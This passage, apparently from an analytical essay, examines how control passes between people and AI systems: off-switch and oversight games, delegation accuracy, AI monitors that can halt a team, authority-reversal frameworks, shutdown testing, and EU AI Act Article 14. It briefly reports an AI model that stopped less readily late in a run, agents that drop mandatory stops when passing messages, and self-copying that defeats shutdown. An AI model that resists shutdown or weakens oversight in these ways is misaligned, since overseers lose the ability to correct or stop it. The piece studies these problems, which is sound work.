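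The rule for automated motorway driving is a strategy of the same kind. The car asks the driver to take over, waits ten seconds, then stops. This works because stopping is fairly safe even if the car has misjudged the situation. Friday's early failures came from giving the last step to an agent that could do real damage with it. In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) suggest using transfer-of-control strategies to decide when today's agents should act, ask or return control. They note that the calculation would also have to cover permissions, reversibility and tools whose effects are uncertain.

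### The Oversight Game

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the off-switch game to a long series of decisions in which both sides learn. At each step, an existing AI system proposes an action. A control layer around it chooses to "play", which carries out the action, or to "ask", while a person simultaneously chooses to "trust" or to "oversee". If the control layer asks and the person oversees, the person can change the action or shut the system down. Otherwise, the proposed action goes ahead.

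Their main theorem is that if the AI gains by switching from asking to playing at some point, the person can't lose by it. This requires two assumptions. The first is that the AI and the person share a score, called a potential, that changes by exactly as much as a party's own payoff whenever that party changes behavior. The second, the "ask-burden" assumption, rules out cases in which the person benefits from being asked for reasons the shared score leaves out.

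The simplest way to satisfy both assumptions is to give the AI and the person the same reward. The theorem is then almost trivial, because anything that benefits one benefits the other by definition. Overman and Bayati present the assumptions as specifications for the designer of the control layer. That is reasonable, but a designer who specifies a shared reward still has to check whether the trained system pursues it.

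The guarantee also weakens quickly when the rewards differ. If each side's reward differs from a shared reward by up to *κ* per step, the person can lose up to 4*κ*/(1 − *γ*), where *γ* is the weight on each future step relative to the one before. With *γ* = 0.99, as in the paper's first experiment, a difference of 0.1 per step allows a loss of up to 40, compared with a penalty of 50 for a safety violation in that experiment. This is a worst case, and the two sides still learned to avoid all violations when Overman and Bayati gave them somewhat different costs.

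The experiment used a grid with patches of lava that the original system had never encountered, and the system's usual route crossed three of them. The simulated person could recognize lava but knew nothing about the goal, and corrected the system by choosing a safe move at random. Violations fell from about 15 percent to zero, and the two sides ended up intervening at 28 percent of steps. This supports the idea, suggested by practice on carrier decks and fire lines, that someone with the authority to stop work can prevent harm without knowing how to do the job.

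A second experiment used 144 scenarios in which an assistant receives incomplete instructions, such as a request to place a first trade without saying what to buy or sell. A language model stood in for the person. By design, no violation followed whenever the AI asked and the simulated person oversaw a risky step. This assumption does not hold for human reviewers who miss most dangerous commands.

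The person also can't intervene when the AI chooses to play. Overman and Bayati imposed this limit to study what leads an AI to ask. The limit gives the person the same blind spot as Waymo's remote assistants.

### Can anyone tell who knows better?

All these models assume that somebody knows who is the better judge, but in practice finding this out is often the hardest part. Dessein's supervisor knows that the technician is fully informed, the machine in the off-switch game is given its overseer's error rate, and Friday's designers estimated how good its decisions and its users' decisions were.

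*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Adding AI tended to help where people were the better judges, but adding people tended to make the results worse where AI was better. Those AI systems are now old, but simple arithmetic suggests that with better ones, it is harder for the combination to beat the better of the two alone.

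Suppose a person answers yes-or-no questions correctly 70 percent of the time and an AI 80 percent, and their errors are independent. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would be right 94 percent of the time. They disagree on 38 percent of questions, and the AI is right in 63 percent of those disagreements. The person can therefore improve on the AI's accuracy only by picking the right answer in more than 63 percent of disagreements. If the AI's accuracy rises to 95 percent, that threshold rises to 89 percent, so even a knowledgeable person can make the results worse by overruling the AI slightly too often.

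Anthropic's experiment with permission requests compared an automatic check with testers only on dangerous commands. When they disagreed, the check was right 99 percent of the time. But the better judge can change from one question to the next within the same task. Claude Code's users seem to know more about plans than about commands, and Anthropic's models improved on its researchers' next steps at some moments but not at others.

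Deciding whether to delegate is easier when the expert allows for the chance that he is wrong. Ottaviani extends the pump model to an expert whose reading is correct only some of the time and random otherwise. Suppose it is correct half the time and the expert has no bias, so he wants exactly what the supervisor wants. If he allows for the unreliable reading by choosing a setting closer to the middle, the loss from delegating to him is about 0.063. If he treats every reading as correct, the loss is 0.083, the same as deciding with no information.

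Sounding unsure is not enough. Mirsky and colleagues point out that expressing confidence is different from being able to tell one's correct judgments from one's incorrect ones. Explanations also don't reliably help people and AI do better together than either would alone, and a fluent one may persuade someone to accept a wrong answer.

Benjamin Lange argues in *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) that AI also hides the signs that normally expose a poor expert. In his view, people can catch human experts in incoherence, logical errors or departures from the standards of their field, whereas AI systems show no hesitation or self-doubt and no reasoning that users can follow. This claim is too strong for current models, which often write out their reasoning and express doubts in it. But Mythos 5 wrote down its doubts before dismissing them, so a reader still has to judge whether the model drew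 the right conclusion.

There is a good argument for simply following a judge with a better record. If the AI is right more often, mixing in one's own opinion will tend to lower accuracy, as it does in the yes-or-no example. Lange accepts that people should usually defer to an AI with a well-established advantage, but names four reasons to hold back:

- The question lies outside the area in which people have tested the AI.
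- There is evidence of bias or repeated errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- The user knows something that the AI has probably not considered.

The last reason is the most useful to someone who knows less than the AI overall. A programmer may understand a command less well than the agent does, but may know that the database the agent is about to delete is the only copy. The programmer can act on this without being the better judge of commands, but only after reading the request closely enough to see which database would be deleted.

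## Proposals for human-AI teams modeled on high-reliability organizations

A working team has to find out who the better judge is, whereas most of the formal models assume that somebody already knows. People on aircraft carriers and in trauma units manage this partly because they can recognize expertise, they want the same outcome, and they can usually take authority back in time. Researchers and regulators have proposed ways to give human-AI teams the same advantages, but none provides all three.

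### People and AI as one organization

In his 2018 note on the five habits, Dietterich argued that in high-risk work, people and AI must function together as a high-reliability organization. Every AI system works inside a human organization that can misuse it or miss its errors, so better software isn't enough. He cited the US Navy's Aegis cruisers, which have an autonomous defense system. The Navy adopted high-reliability practices on these ships after one of them, the Vincennes, accidentally shot down an Iranian airliner and killed everyone aboard.

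Dietterich derives several demands on AI from the habits:

- It should watch its own behavior, the human team and the surroundings for anomalies, near misses and side effects.
- It should combine diverse models, so that an error in one does less damage.
- People should be able to understand its structure and predict its behavior.
- It should help people improvise plans instead of following a fixed policy.
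- It should keep track of its own expertise and that of each operator, so that it can send a problem to the right person.

Sending problems to the right person comes closest to migration of authority, and is probably the hardest demand to meet. An AI has to notice when it can't handle a problem, and the coding agents in Scale AI's tests often overlooked gaps in their instructions. It also has to know things about people that few records contain, such as which technician rebuilt the valve last month. Dietterich's short note tests none of these ideas. It discusses errors, but not an AI with aims of its own.

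Dietterich also argues against deploying AI where the surrounding organization cannot be reliable. At 15 public events, face recognition helped police in South Wales catch 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants, but it also raised 2,451 false alarms, about 91 percent of all its alerts. He thinks a police force could still use it reliably if staff checked every alert, but an officer wearing a face-recognizing body camera could not do this while confronting someone believed to be armed.

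This rule is the most useful part of the note because it can forbid a particular use of software without rejecting the software itself. It would have counted against Uber's decision to have one person supervise each test car alone. But the organization that wants the system is often the one that judges beforehand whether it can cope. Planting false alerts and counting how many the staff catch, much as Apollo proposes for AI companies, would give outsiders evidence to check.

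### Letting an AI stop an overconfident team

Dietterich goes further and suggests that AI should watch the human team for faults such as overconfidence, complacency and hubris. An AI that detects them "should be empowered to halt operations".

People sometimes fail to stop things they have every right to stop. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a man who fell on an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, in February 2026 and was caught in the steps. For more than twenty minutes, riders passed him and nobody pressed the marked stop button. He died ten days later. An overconfident team is even less likely to stop itself, because its members don't think anything is wrong.

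Such a monitor could make many wrongful halts. Suppose a team is dangerously overconfident on one shift in 100, and a monitor catches 90 percent of those shifts but also halts 5 percent of the others. Over 10,000 shifts, it makes 90 correct halts and 495 wrongful ones, so about 85 percent of its halts are mistakes. The monitor is still worth having if a correct halt prevents more than 5.5 times the harm that a wrongful one causes. That seems likely for a chemical delivery that can wait an hour, but not for surgery that is already under way.

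Overconfidence is also much harder to measure than the distance between two aircraft. At Mann Gulch, a monitor looking for overconfidence might have flagged Dodge, who was right to light a fire in front of his crew. Breaches of procedure are a better trigger. On the Greeneville, a monitor could have flagged the hurried preparations and the skipped briefing without judging anyone's character.

Dietterich doesn't discuss who may lift the halt. If the team can restart at once, an overconfident team will do so. If only the AI can lift the halt, it decides whether the work happens at all, which goes beyond the authority to stop it. The better choice is a person outside the team who is on duty and has to answer within a set time. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) recommends that systems for interrupting AI agents include a safe way to resume if the interruption was unwarranted, and a halted human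 team would need one too. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found that only seven contained binding requirements about stopping, and none gave a complete account of when operation may resume.

A halt can also affect more people than intended. According to Perez, the US government ordered Anthropic on June 12, 2026, to bar foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It finished restoring access on July 1, after training a classifier to block the method of bypassing safeguards that had prompted the order.

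### Dynamic Authority Reversal

*Human–AI Handovers* (2026) offers a more detailed design, called Dynamic Authority Reversal. Authority can move several times within one decision, between four states:

- *Human leads.* The AI advises, and nothing happens until a person actively approves it.
- *AI leads.* The AI's proposal takes effect unless a person overrides it within a set time.
- *Co-leadership.* Neither can act alone, and an agreed procedure combines their judgments.
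- *Mutual override.* Either one has called a halt, and nothing happens until someone resolves the problem.

Four kinds of trigger move authority between these states. The AI gains authority if it outperforms people by a set margin for long enough. People regain it when a case needs judgment about its context. Too much risk, or a conflict with a legal or ethical rule, either halts the process or returns it to a person. Every state has a time limit that forces a human review, and a log records who led, why, and what each party did.

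The paper's example is a hospital that uses AI to look for pneumonia in chest X-rays:

1. A radiologist makes every diagnosis, with the AI's assessment as advice.
2. The hospital audits 500 routine cases in which the AI was more than 95 percent confident, and finds it 8 percentage points more accurate than radiologists. The AI now leads on such cases, and its diagnosis stands unless a radiologist overrides it within 60 seconds.
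3. A new X-ray arrives. The AI is 97 percent confident, but the patient's history is atypical. A detector for unfamiliar cases halts the diagnosis.
4. The radiologist examines the case and takes the lead on it.

Elsewhere the paper suggests that the AI might gain the lead when its advantage reaches 7 points and lose it only when the advantage falls to 3. At 5 points, whoever is leading continues to lead. This gap, known as hysteresis, stops authority from flipping back and forth as it would if performance hovered around a single threshold.

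A four-point gap is narrow for an audit of this size. If the AI were right 96 percent of the time and radiologists 88 percent, with independent errors, an audit of 500 cases would measure the difference to within about 3 percentage points. An audit of 100 cases would measure it only to within about 7, so chance alone could shift authority between the AI and the radiologists.

A bigger problem arises once the AI is leading, because radiologists no longer diagnose the routine cases and the hospital can't compare their performance with the AI's. It would have to keep giving them a random sample of those cases to read without the AI's answer. Even then, if radiologists lost skill, as the Polish colonoscopy doctors may have, the AI's advantage would grow even if the AI didn't improve. The threshold for returning authority to the radiologists would become harder to reach just as they had more need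 to rebuild their skill.

The 60-second override also leaves formal authority with the radiologist while real authority passes to the AI. The paper holds the radiologist responsible for missing a detectable error. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) argues that a person's responsibility should match both their authority and their ability to control the system. A radiologist with a full queue and a minute for each image may have the authority to override the AI but not the ability to control it.

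This proposal does the most of any here to recognize expertise, because it measures performance instead of assuming it. It returns authority in time when an unusual case triggers a halt, but an end-of-shift review may find a mistake after the patient has gone home. A committee of clinicians, ethicists and patients sets the thresholds, which helps people settle their own disagreements but doesn't check the AI's goals. The four states also leave out a common arrangement in which a person gives instructions and an AI carries them out, as with coding agents.

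The framework offers ten propositions but no data, and its central claim, that shifting authority produces better decisions than fixed roles, is still untested. Some related evidence conflicts with the framework on what should trigger a shift. Studies cited by the National Academies generally found that people performed better and had less workload when they, rather than the system, decided when to change the level of automation, though few such studies exist.

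### Safe shutdown as a kind of handoff

Critch and Krueger (2020) started from the question of how to switch an AI off. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* lists 29 research directions that might reduce the risk of human extinction, including general methods for safe shutdown and handoff.

One proposal is to treat shutdown as a special case of handoff. A system that stops acting while driving a car or flying an aircraft can kill people, so a safe shutdown has to leave a situation from which a person can safely continue. Under this proposal, researchers could test this cheaply by letting other AI systems stand in for the person during training.

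Critch and Krueger also warn that success in simple cases can create false confidence. A method that works for handing control from one car to one driver might fail when an automated air traffic system hands over to a room of controllers, who first have to coordinate among themselves. Similarly, powering down a machine stops a simple program but not one that has already copied itself elsewhere.

Researchers have since built parts of what Critch and Krueger wanted. *ShutdownMod* (2026) inserts a shutdown request at a chosen point in a recorded task and checks whether the agent stops. Testers can compare early and late requests, which is useful because Anthropic's research model stopped less readily when it was far into a run. But the test doesn't check whether the agent leaves its work in a state that someone else can take over, which Critch and Krueger also wanted.

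*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets a higher standard, under which people should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, using controls that the agent cannot tamper with. Developers should provide steps short of termination, such as slowing the agent down or isolating it. Whoever controls the environment where the agent runs is responsible for undoing the agent's effects when necessary.

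Most software cannot support reversal at every point. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) points out that a product can undo an action only if its designers preserved what is needed to reverse it. In the incidents it examines, users could hand over authority but had almost no controls between full operation and shutdown. Those who regained control usually did so from outside the product, through an administrator, a second device or, in one case, police entering an apartment.

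These tools and guidelines mainly help people take back authority in time. They barely address whether the person taking over knows enough to use it. The general method that Critch and Krueger called for still seems to be missing.

### Making the recipient confirm

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety engineering for robots, argues that every transfer of authority must be explicit. A record should show who or what had control, when that changed, what information supported the change, and whether the recipient took over. Otherwise each party may expect the other to act, much as the captain and the officer of the deck did on the Greeneville.

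The survey also lists the information a handover should give the recipient: the current state, the hazard, the task under way, the system's limitations, the available actions and the time left to respond. Fire commanders give each other a similar briefing. The pilots of Air France 447 received very little of this information from their aircraft.

Confirmation alone would not have saved them, because the flying copilot confirmed at once that he had the controls but didn't understand what was wrong. Current customer-service products also hand over control without checking understanding. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) describes three products, from Microsoft, Intercom and Salesforce, that pass a conversation's history or a summary to a human employee, and reports finding no evidence that any of them tests whether the employee has understood it.

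A better confirmation would have the recipient state the problem and the next step before the system gives up control. This takes time, so the system has to keep the situation safe in the meantime, and it needs a fallback if nobody answers. An automated car can stop, but a robot that is supporting a person can't just do that, so the survey suggests alternatives such as holding steady or setting down the load. The survey also recommends that work resume only after someone has fixed the problem and renewed the system's authority.

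A person should be able to take control from a machine without its confirmation, because a machine that had to confirm the change could block it. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) expresses this as a mathematical rule. Control passes from the person to the machine only if both confirm, but the person can take it back without the machine's confirmation. Senior surgeons in the trauma unit can take control back from juniors in the same way.

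In experiments for *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026), handover reports that combined an outgoing worker's account with system data scored higher on estimated usefulness than reports based on either source alone. The workers' accounts included strategy that the automated reports missed. Nobody has yet tested whether these reports help the next person do the job.

AI agents can lose important restrictions when they pass messages to each other. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) studied cases where one agent rewords a mandatory stop, such as one for a missing approval, for the next agent. A separate model judged that information was lost in 28 percent of handoffs when the message put a deadline ahead of the stop, and in none when the restriction was passed on directly. Agents should therefore pass on restrictions in their original words, separate from any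 summary.

Handing over control explicitly makes it clear who has it and can speed up its return. It doesn't establish that the recipient is the right person, or that an agent giving the briefing wants the recipient to succeed.

### Article 14 and its postponed start

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will make some of these ideas compulsory for "high-risk" systems, which include some biometric identification systems. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and remain aware that they may rely on it too much. They must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts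 it in a safe state.

The words "in a safe state" matter because stopping a system can still leave people in danger. The Ethiopian Airlines crew could cut the power that MCAS used, but they were then left with a wheel too hard to turn. Perez points out that the law doesn't settle who may stop a system, when they may stop it, what counts as a safe state, or who is accountable if nobody acts. A right to override also doesn't ensure that people use it. The testers in Anthropic's experiment could have refused every dangerous command, but they approved most of them.

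Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. The police work that Dietterich worried about could therefore be exempt from the article's strongest safeguard.

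These rules do not apply yet. An amending law published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postponed them from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to August 2, 2028, for those covered by product safety law. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it concerns quality management. Providers therefore still have little official detail on what counts as an adequate stop.

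Article 14 of the EU AI Act protects overseers' formal authority to take back control, and it gives some weight to expertise by requiring that they understand the system. It doesn't require anyone to show that an overseer could recognize a bad decision in time.

### Whether an AI can be a member of the team

All these proposals borrow from research on people, and one could object that an AI cannot be a team member in the sense the fieldwork assumed. Officers on a carrier shared the danger, succeeded or failed with their unit, and had often done each other's jobs, whereas an AI has no career or life at stake. The National Academies describe a related criticism from Dekker and Woods, among others, that scales of automation treat people and machines as interchangeable.

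The National Academies side with the researchers Kaber and Endsley, who reply that such scales show how people and machines can share control of a task, and that the division can change over time. People can also defer to a machine without regarding it as a colleague, as pilots do when they follow TCAS. Cavalcante Siebert and coauthors ask for four properties, none of which makes the AI a colleague or requires people to treat it as partly to blame: an explicit definition of the morally significant situations in which the system should operate, compatible representations in people and AI, responsibility that matches authority and ability, and links between the AI's actions and people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

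This reply is convincing for narrow systems, whose goals engineers can test, but weaker for agents doing open-ended work. On a carrier, a shared stake gave officers a reason to trust an expert whose judgment they couldn't check. Without that shared stake, an organization needs separate evidence about what the AI is trying to do, and none of these proposals shows how to get it.

Strangers in a trauma unit can work together by relying on each person's position as a rough guide to their training. An AI can keep its name and position while an update changes its abilities overnight. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that evidence about a system can stop being valid when its model changes, and that a major change may require a new evaluation. People who had learned when to defer to the old version would have to treat the new one more like a newly arrived resident whose abilities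 they don't yet know.
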